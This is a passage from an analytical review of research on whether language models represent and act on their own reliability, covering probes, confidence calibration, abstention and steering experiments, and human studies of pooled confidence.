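Kadavath and colleagues also studied two quantities, P(True) and P(IK). To measure P(True), they showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True". They note that this is a question about the world, because whether Washington was the first president does not depend on the model. P(IK) is the probability that the model "knows" the answer, estimated from the question alone. They regard whether the model knows the answer as a question about the model itself.

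To obtain P(IK), they drew 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict what share of them would be correct. They trained one version only on trivia and another on every kind of question in this table except the maths problems:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, broader training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
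| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability therefore transferred unevenly to new kinds of question, and calibration on them was often poor. P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when they added an encyclopedia article about Idaho's hall of fame. This rise shows that P(IK) did not reflect only how obscure the topic was, but the article would make the question easier for any reader.

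Because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole network to produce P(IK), their result shows what a model can learn to predict about its answers. It does not show that the signal was there before. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, left the models unchanged and trained only probes. They studied four models with seven or eight billion parameters on ten sets of questions. Their main discovery was that the activity at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, is especially informative. These are the AUROCs for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

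| Measure | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Orgad and colleagues then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. On some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still regularly give a wrong one.

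However, the probe that chooses between answers may be detecting information about the world. Activity that favours Hartford over New Haven could represent a fact about Connecticut rather than the reliability of the model's memory. The probe at the end of the question is better evidence that the model carries a signal about its chances of answering correctly, because the model has not yet written an answer.

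A probe trained on one set of questions rarely outperformed the token scores on another, except when the two sets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several skill-specific signals and no universal one.

### What recent probes have found

Later studies confirm that probes can predict success before a model starts to answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a model's activity just after it read a programming task to predict whether its first attempt would pass the tests. The AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based only on prompt length.

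*No Answer Needed* (2025) found that the direction of activity that predicts success on trivia also transfers to several other kinds of question, but not well to school maths problems. Predictors that used only a separate system's numerical summary of the question's text did slightly better on trivia but much worse on new questions. This suggests that the model's activity contains information that the wording alone does not provide.

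Probes can also be better calibrated than a model's verbal confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two on 3,020 forecasts by an eight-billion-parameter model. The average gap between confidence and the observed frequency of correct forecasts was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for verbal confidence. The probe kept its advantage on questions from two new news sources, and on one of these verbal confidence had an AUROC of only 0.59. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which verbal confidence was near chance on questions where probes reached 0.6 to 0.8.

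### Verbal confidence in newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options with a confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, while five models did worse than guessing. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105.

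Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored about 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence distinguished between questions. But a quarter of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, were unanswerable without special access. A model can give low confidence on these without any information about itself.

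*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found overconfidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This pattern would arise if confidence fell as questions got harder, but by too little. In one task, the models guessed how old someone would be at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

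Some newer models are better calibrated on average. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while some other models were overconfident by nearly 30 points. But even the model whose confidence best separated right from wrong answers was on average only 12.4 points more confident when it was right. Results also depend on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence on question answering fell between 90 and 100%.

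### Is the signal specific to the model?

A signal that tracks how hard a question is for everyone still carries metacognitive information, but it would not be evidence that the model contains anything specifically about its own processing. Josef Perner's object-level interpretation of opting out in monkeys raises the same problem.

Some of what probes detect comes from the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activity through the same layers several times. Token probabilities and features of the question together predicted success with an AUROC of 0.681, and internal activity alone reached 0.683. Adding the activity to the other predictors improved the AUROC by only about 0.05.

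The paper also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, however, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the pairs where the wrong answer did not conclude first. The probe had apparently detected when the model was about to commit to an answer.

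Comparing models is a more direct test. If a model has special information about its own reliability, it should predict its own success better than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on two models with the same design but different training data. On trivia questions that only the first model answered correctly, its average P(IK) was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the first model's average was 0.41 and the second's was 0.48. Each model therefore had some information specific to itself, though not much.

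Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage in two larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. On roughly 3,500 exam questions, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. When both models were also given Llama's answer, Qwen predicted more accurately than Llama, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

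Xiao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on the past successes and failures of eight models. It predicted which of Llama's answers were correct with an AUROC 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. The comparison favours the smaller model, because it had learnt from marked answers and Llama had not. The result shows that another model can predict a model's errors well, but not that the model lacks information about its own reliability.

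*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested stated confidence in 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was asked whether it could answer a set of questions, and the study compared models on the questions where one said yes and another said no. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, the model that said yes should tend to do better on those questions. The correlation between confidence and performance was only 0.037 for factual questions, and it disappeared for pairs of models with similar overall accuracy.

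When asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, models with special training in reasoning often solved it and reported the result as their confidence. Moran and Whiting do not count this apparent exception as self-knowledge, because the model is only doing the task early.

They also asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses to predict success. The average judgment of all the models predicted success better than the model's own answers in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions, for example, the AUROC was 0.62 for its own judgments and 0.75 for the group's. But averaging also removes errors peculiar to one model, so the group's average could predict better even if each model had some private information.

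A model's activity may contain information that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its own activity as it read the question. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activity. They used five sets of 1,000 to 10,000 questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and later added one with 32 billion. On the full sets, the probes that used a model's own activity were not consistently better than those that used another model's.

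Two models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success usually predicts the other's too. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was hiding an advantage of probing a model's own activity, so they looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On the factual questions in this set, probes of a model's own activity predicted its success better than probes of the other model's activity. The advantage on trivia was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. There was no advantage in mathematics.

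This effect is small, and even a model's own activity predicted its success poorly on these questions. For Gemma-2-9B, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 on trivia. The selection also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of the other model's own success now makes the probe's predictions worse. But this disadvantage could arise only if the other model's activity contained information specific to its own success, so the result still supports the view that such signals exist.

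For factual questions, the signal may reflect how familiar the model is with the terms in the question. When Ashuach and colleagues gave a model only the names and nouns from trivia questions, a probe of its activity still achieved about 75% of its original above-chance performance. A name may be unfamiliar because it is obscure in general or because it was rare in that particular model's training data. Differences in training data would explain why the model's own activity helps with facts but not with mathematics, where difficulty seems to depend more on the problem than on the model.

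## Do language models act on that information?

A language model can have information about its own reliability and still answer every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) examines whether models act on this information. The researchers studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 80 billion. None of these is a current frontier model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The researchers also tested a Llama model but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that were fairly willing to abstain.

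### Abstaining without a set threshold

In the first of four phases, Kumaran and colleagues gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and no option to abstain. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, after temperature scaling fitted on a separate set of questions. In the second phase, the model saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The confidence measured in the first phase can't have been a by-product of a decision to abstain, because the model could not yet abstain.

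GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers compared how well its earlier confidence and three rival explanations predicted which questions it abstained on. The pseudo-*R*² in the table measures how much each predictor improves on assuming the same abstention rate for every question, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Predictor of abstention | Pseudo-*R*² |
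|---|---|
| Confidence in the first phase | 0.106 |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording of the question | 0.017 |
| Ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia | 0.005 |

"Difficulty" here is how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Its abstention therefore followed its confidence on a given occasion more closely than its usual success with the question. When confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the probability of abstaining fell by about 12. This counts against the idea that GPT-4o had simply learnt to avoid hard-looking questions, like the agent in the earlier example that opted out of faint lines. But 0.106 is far below 1, so most of the variation in abstention had some other source.

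The instructions also allow an object-level explanation of the abstentions. They told GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it should abstain if it saw no clearly correct one, although every question did have a correct option. On a question about who won an award, for example, GPT-4o may therefore have abstained because it judged that none of the four people listed had won, which is a judgment about the award rather than about its own memory.

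### How much of its confidence did GPT-4o use?

GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right. Choosing which questions to answer at random would have left its accuracy at about 63.7%, so abstaining selectively raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. It could have improved more by answering only the questions on which its earlier confidence was highest.

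To estimate how much more, suppose that confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both correct and wrong answers, and that the average is higher by *d* for correct ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

If wrong answers average 0 and the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds t, then:

share answered = 0.637 × Φ(d − t) + 0.363 × Φ(−t)

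accuracy = 0.637 × Φ(d − t) ÷ share answered

The main text of the paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence, but this figure seems to come from the separate questions used for calibration. A table in the supplement gives 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions, and the paper does not explain the difference. An AUROC of 0.746 means that *d* is about 0.94. Answering 43.4% of the questions would require a threshold of about 0.79.

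| How GPT-4o selects the 43.4% of questions it answers | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.7% |
| As it did in the experiment | 69.1% |
| Highest confidence, if the AUROC is 0.746 | About 82% |
| Highest confidence, if the AUROC is 0.90 | About 94% |

The lower AUROC is the relevant one because it comes from the questions on which GPT-4o could abstain. Based on that AUROC, GPT-4o achieved about 30% of the improvement that its confidence made possible. The DeepSeek model answered only 18% of the questions and got 76.7% of those right, compared with 67.7% when it had to answer every question. The same calculation gives a possible accuracy of about 86%, so the DeepSeek model achieved about half of the possible improvement.

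These are rough estimates, partly because the models sometimes changed their answers between phases. In the second phase, GPT-4o's original choice was still the most probable of the four answers on only 82% of the questions. On the rest, its earlier confidence was for an answer that was no longer the most probable.

Something besides confidence influences abstention. Kumaran and colleagues used probes to examine Gemma's activity just before it answered in the first phase. Even after they accounted for Gemma's token-based and verbal confidence, this activity predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. The remaining information about correctness did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). The researchers do not know what the additional information is, but Gemma does not seem to have been drawing on better, hidden knowledge of which answers were right.

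### Steering Gemma's confidence

In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity. They used activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a network's activity to see how its behaviour changes. To construct the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained and calculated a margin for each:

m = max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) − C_abstain

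Here C_1 to C_4 are Gemma's calibrated probabilities for the four answers, and C_abstain is its probability for abstaining. The researchers averaged Gemma's activity over 25 questions with a large margin and subtracted its average activity over 25 questions with a small margin. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's activity should raise its confidence, and subtracting the vector should lower it.

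They tried this on 500 other questions, steering one layer at a time. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. Across layers 30 to 40, it abstained on an average of 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. General damage to the network would not easily explain changes in both directions. Of the questions it still answered, Gemma got 59.2% right with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 53.7% right with the strongest steering towards high confidence, as we would expect if low confidence made it somewhat more selective about which questions to answer.

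The researchers attributed about 67% of steering's effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the four answers, and about 26% to a change in the rule that connects confidence to abstention. They concluded that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

### Reading a signal or choosing between options?

This conclusion is partly circular. Gemma gave whichever of the five options had the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin *m* was negative. The researchers built the steering vector from this same margin. If adding the vector consistently shifted the margin, it was almost certain to change how often Gemma abstained.

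The same problem affects the analysis of how steering worked. Without steering, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.35, the margin falls to −0.05 and Gemma abstains. A negative margin and the choice to abstain are the same event, but the analysis treats the change in the margin, −0.17, as a step between steering and the choice.

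A similar result could occur without metacognition. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose a drink and builds a vector from cases where it strongly preferred tea to coffee, minus cases where the two were close. Adding this vector should make the model choose tea more often. The vector would change the outcome of a competition between two options, but we wouldn't say it raised the model's estimate of its own reliability.

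Competition could also explain the second phase. Suppose the abstention option always scores 2. The model will then answer if its best answer scores 4 and abstain if it scores 1.5. Low scores tend to accompany errors, so the model will tend to abstain when its best answer is unreliable, even if no separate process assesses that answer. Carruthers's account of monkeys has the same structure, with an animal's tendencies to act competing in strength.

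Kumaran and colleagues have several reasons for preferring their interpretation. They built the vector only from correct answers, so it should not simply separate good performance from bad. They took it from the second phase because a steering vector should come from the situation in which it will be used. Steering worked best at an intermediate layer, which suggests that it affected something earlier than the final scores. The probabilities of the four answers, excluding the abstention option, also changed more between phases when the models abstained, which the researchers take as a sign that a model reconsiders the answers when it is unsure.

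None of these reasons removes the circularity, since an intermediate layer can contain the beginnings of a preference between options. The last finding is evidence against the simple view that the model adds a fifth option and leaves everything else unchanged. But a change in the instructions also shifts probabilities more easily when the answers are nearly tied, so the probabilities might have moved more on those questions anyway.

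A better test would change the competition among the answers without changing support for the best one. Suppose the best answer scores 5, abstaining scores 4 and the other three answers each score 0. The model's confidence in its best answer, relative to the other three, is about 98%. If the researcher replaces one of the wrong answers with a very plausible one that scores 4.9, this confidence falls to about 52%. On the competition account, the model should still answer, because 5 is greater than 4. A model that used its confidence as a guide to reliability should become more likely to abstain.

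Even if the competition account is right, the model may still use a reliability signal. Training might have given the abstention option its strength because answers with weaker scores tended to be wrong. The competition would then compare the strength of an answer with a threshold, and the score of the best answer could meet the conditions set out earlier for a metacognitive representation. As with the population code for sight and touch, a mechanism can use reliability without a separate component that measures it. The steering experiment doesn't establish why the abstention option has that strength.

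### Telling a model how confident it should be

The fourth phase provides evidence that doesn't depend on the steering vector. Kumaran and colleagues told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to ask for advice from a model that knew all the answers. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. All four models abstained more often as it rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, including this confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-*R*² from 0.105 to 0.241.

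A fixed habit would not produce this result, and the models answered each question separately, so they could not have learnt a new habit for each threshold. But a model could also respond by making abstention generally more attractive when the number in the instructions is higher, without comparing that number with its confidence. The sizes of the effects help to show how close the models came to making the comparison:

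| Model | Threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain when 80% confident | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 1.05 |
| Exact obedience | 80% | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek came close to giving confidence and the threshold equal weight, and its decisions to answer or abstain were the least sharply divided. The fitted rule implies that it abstained only about 62% of the time when the threshold was 20 points above the point where it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

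GPT-4o's behaviour at low thresholds is especially hard to reconcile with the instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that the model abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so any coherent estimate must give the most probable option at least 25%. A model that compared such an estimate with the threshold would never have abstained at 10%.

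Gemma's result also depended on the wording of its instructions. With the other models' instructions, it rarely abstained at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This selection helped ensure that Gemma would respond to the threshold, but not that its earlier confidence would predict which questions it declined. Gemma could evidently follow such a policy, but it did not do so with every wording of the instructions.

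### Deciding after giving an answer

The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in words, on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, these ratings predicted abstention even after accounting for the token probabilities. This is some evidence against the competition account, because the model gave its rating separately, after seeing its own answer. But the ratings were worse at separating correct from wrong answers. For GPT-4o, their AUROC was 0.546, only slightly better than chance. A signal that barely tracks correctness is a poor candidate for a representation of reliability, even if it influences abstention.

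Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this problem with a design in which abstaining does not compete with the possible answers. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without knowing that it can later abstain. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The design resembles the experiments in which a rat chooses an answer and then decides how long to wait for a reward.

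Kumaran tested four models that answered immediately and four that reasoned first, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think. Every model withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones on every set of questions. The difference ranged from about 3 to 22 percentage points for the models that answered immediately, and from about 5 to 26 for those that reasoned first. Showing the answer and withholding it are still competing options, but neither is an answer to the original question. So the competition between answers and abstention in the earlier experiment can't fully explain selective abstention.

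Verbal confidence predicted a model's later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all the comparisons. This gap alone would not be surprising if models used their confidence to decide. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, for example, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if their AUROC for correctness were only 0.7.

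To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that answered immediately, what remained still predicted their decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it did not predict correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the available information about correctness. That seems reasonable for these models, because token probabilities were the best predictor of correctness, but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty may be spread over a long chain of thought.

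The same separation appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. Kumaran trained probes on its activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining:

| What the probe predicts | Just after the question | Just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will withhold the answer | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The entries are the highest AUROCs that the probes reached. At the layer where the later decision was easiest to predict, the two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions of activity, so moving the activity along one direction would hardly change the other probe's output. The model had apparently almost decided whether to stand by its answer before it received the choice, and this leaning had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

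Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 on 200 test questions while it decided whether to withhold its answers. This time the vectors came from differences in confidence just after the answer, not from the margin between answering and abstaining, which avoids the circularity in the earlier experiment. One vector represented verbal confidence and another represented token probabilities, each with the direction for the other removed. Both changed how often Gemma 4 withheld its answers.

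The paper emphasises the direction for verbal confidence, but I think the one related to token probabilities is more relevant to metacognition. The part of verbal confidence that token probabilities cannot predict is only weakly related to correctness, so it fails the first of the earlier conditions for representing reliability. Token probabilities do correlate with correctness, and steering along the direction related to them affected the decision, so they are the better candidate for a reliability signal that the model uses. However, the evidence comes from a single model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

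### Names that suppress a refusal

Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on a signal much simpler than an estimate of confidence. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. They looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept. Features that promote a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model therefore answers "basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the refusal features stay active and the model replies that it doesn't know.

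The researchers tested this explanation by activating the features for a known answer while asking about Michael Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess. The circularity objection applies less to this intervention than to the vector for Gemma 3, because the features respond to what the model recognises and were not defined by the gap between answering and refusing.

Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer correctly. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Recognising his name suppressed the refusal, but the model apparently could not recall any of his papers. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that the names in a question contain much of the information a probe needs to predict a model's success.

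One could interpret the signal as representing that a person is famous, which is a fact about the world. But if training preserved the mechanism because it prevented errors, Shea's theory suggests that the signal represents whether the model knows something about the person, and that it misrepresents this in the Karpathy case. Refusing to answer questions about Michael Batkin is useful because the model has no information about him, and it would be just as useful if he were famous among people whose writing was missing from the training data. The circuit concerns one kind of question in one model, so we can't infer from it how models decide when they are unsure about, say, a proof.

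### Passing a question to a teammate

Abstaining is most useful if someone else can take over. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models with a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The model sees how often the teammate has been right and tries to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. Suppose the teammate is right on 60% of questions, while the model is right on 80% of one half and 20% of the other. The team gets 50% right if the model answers every question, 60% if it passes every question, and 70% if it answers only the half on which it does well.

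Ackerman gave the game to models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. He measured whether a model tended to keep the questions it had answered correctly in an earlier test. In case the model was relying on how hard a question looked, he controlled for features such as the question's topic, its length and human ratings of its difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

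Many models showed a significant effect, and newer models generally did better, but the effects were small. The largest partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3, out of a maximum of 1. Decisions correlated more strongly with the uncertainty in the models' earlier token probabilities, at up to nearly 0.5. We would expect this pattern if models partly use a signal that is an imperfect guide to their accuracy.

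Models often relied on misleading cues instead. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models tending to delegate questions they were better at or keep ones they were worse at. Several models, for example, tended to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at these. OpenAI's models usually delegated too little, and some models kept questions even when the teammate had a perfect record. Almost all the models took the teammate's record into account, delegating more to a better teammate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than both the model and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

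Ackerman considers the objection that possible answers might compete with the option to delegate, and so influence the decision without the model assessing itself. He therefore tried a version in which the model produced only a decision to answer or delegate, and found that models could still succeed. Together with Kumaran's later design, this is good evidence that models can abstain selectively even when abstention and the answers don't compete in the same list. The models may still have used subtler cues to difficulty, which Ackerman acknowledges he may not have fully eliminated.

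The models also gave different answers in the game than in the earlier test on nearly 30% of the questions they kept, even though nothing relevant to the answer had changed. Their confidence may therefore have changed too. Some of their apparent failure to use confidence could arise because the earlier test did not measure the confidence they had during the game.

### When mistakes become more costly

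A system that uses its confidence well should abstain more often when errors become more expensive. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If *c* is the chance of being correct, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, so it is worthwhile only if:

c > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident if a wrong answer loses one point, and only when it is more than 90% confident if a wrong answer loses nine. With the nine-point penalty, answering at 80% confidence would lose an average of one point per question.

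*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models abstain more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, which is correct because the penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But they didn't abstain more often. On two sets of very hard questions, their average scores became negative, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

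*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence after they had answered improved their scores. This is a clear case of metacognitive information that a researcher can use and the model largely does not. It also shows why the results of the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to ordinary use. In that phase, the instructions stated the confidence that the model needed, whereas the models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* had to work out the threshold from the penalty.

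Some failures seem to come from having to do several things at once. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also describes a 2025 experiment in which frontier models of the time refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. They made better choices when the researchers presented the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected reward. So a model may have both the information and the rule but fail to combine them when it has to answer in a single step.

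### Training models to abstain

Developers can train models to decline questions that they would probably get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites several successful examples from 2024, but the later results it summarises are mixed. In one experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning with a stated threshold did not adjust their decisions to that threshold. In another, by Mohamadi and colleagues, a single model trained to adapt to different penalties responded to them only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than an external rule that applied a threshold to confidence.

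These results fit the earlier distinction between a habit of opting out and a comparison with a threshold. A model trained for one penalty can learn how cautious to be on average. It may also learn to use a reliability signal, because declining questions it would probably get wrong improves its score. But it does not need to learn how the required confidence changes with the penalty. Its success therefore shows that training can make abstention more useful, without showing that the model has learned to use its confidence flexibly.

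Alternatively, software outside the model can make the decision. In *MIRROR*, a benchmark of how well language models know and use their own abilities, Wang (2026) favours such external support over improved self-knowledge as a way to make autonomous systems safer. For instance, a program might read a model's confidence and send the question to a person whenever the confidence falls below 90%. The program would then be a consumer of the model's reliability signal, although the model itself would be no better at using it. If the developers connected the program to the model because the signal correlates with accuracy, the signal could be a metacognitive representation for the combined system, even if it was not one for the model alone.

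## What does it add if a system can report its reliability, and does that bear on consciousness?

When a person says "I'm not sure", someone else can act on her reliability signal. Shea and colleagues think explicit metacognition is for sharing such signals. They distinguish it from an automatic kind, which regulates processing within one individual and doesn't need words or awareness. Some theories of consciousness give metacognition a central role, but they differ over whether it has to be explicit.

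### Two systems of metacognition

The distinction builds on an older one in psychology between "System 1" and "System 2". System 1 covers fast, automatic processes, many of which can run at once. System 2 is slower, takes one step at a time and depends on working memory, the limited capacity people use to hold information in mind and manipulate it. Its representations are typically conscious, in the sense that a person can report them, reason with them and remember them.

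A person's brain may rely less on sight when a signal indicates that her vision is poor, without her noticing. This is an example of system 1 metacognition. Shea and colleagues think that many animals are capable of it and that simple reinforcement learning could produce it. They think that system 2 metacognition, which puts such information into a form that a person can express, is probably unique to humans.

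Shea and colleagues argue that people need a kind of metacognition they can report, even if the automatic kind works well, because a brain can learn only from signals it receives. Suppose two people are carrying a table down a dark staircase, and the one in front gives directions. A signal in her brain is large when she sees badly. Her brain can learn to rely on touch when the signal is large, just as it can learn from any other cue. Her partner should trust her directions less at those moments, but his brain can't learn to do this from her signal because it doesn't receive it. If she says "I can hardly see", he can take that into account.

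On Shea and colleagues' account, metacognition lets a person who saw a rabbit tell someone else how good a view he had of it. This differs from the theory that metacognition exists to help people work out what others are thinking, for example by inferring that another person has seen a rabbit.

Besides making a signal reportable, system 2 has to work out how to respond to it, for instance by trying harder or giving less weight to someone's opinion. It may also have to estimate reliability from several weak cues. People can then teach each other what to do when their own thinking fails. For example, someone who runs out of animals to name can learn from another person to think of farm animals and then pets.

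Shea and colleagues claim that explicit metacognition helps people act together. They also make the bolder claim that it evolved for this purpose, and that using it to guide one's own behaviour came later as a side effect. The experiments on pairs bear mainly on the first claim.

### How two people pool their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, asked pairs of people to find a faint target. On each trial, both partners saw two displays, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch, the target, had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each partner first decided alone which display contained the target. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and the researchers then usually told them the correct answer.

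The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, by how steeply her answers changed with the difference in contrast. It is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in her perception. They compared the pairs with four rules:

| What the pair does when partners disagree | Sensitivity of the pair | If *s* is 1 and 1 | If *s* is 1 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
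| Follows the more accurate partner | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Compares confidence | (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Shares the evidence and its noise separately | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.03 |

People approximately follow the last rule when they combine sight and touch. Comparing confidence works less well for unequal partners because confidence merges the strength of the evidence with its noise. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* illustrates this with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether the bowler's foot crossed a line. Suppose the first umpire saw the foot 1 cm over the line, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the second saw it 6 cm behind, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Dividing each distance by its standard deviation gives 1 for the first umpire and 1.5 for the second. If all positions were equally likely beforehand,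 they are 84% and 93% confident, so they follow the second umpire. If they could share the distances and the noise separately, they would divide each distance by its variance, getting 1 for the first umpire and 6/16, or about 0.38, for the second, and would follow the first.

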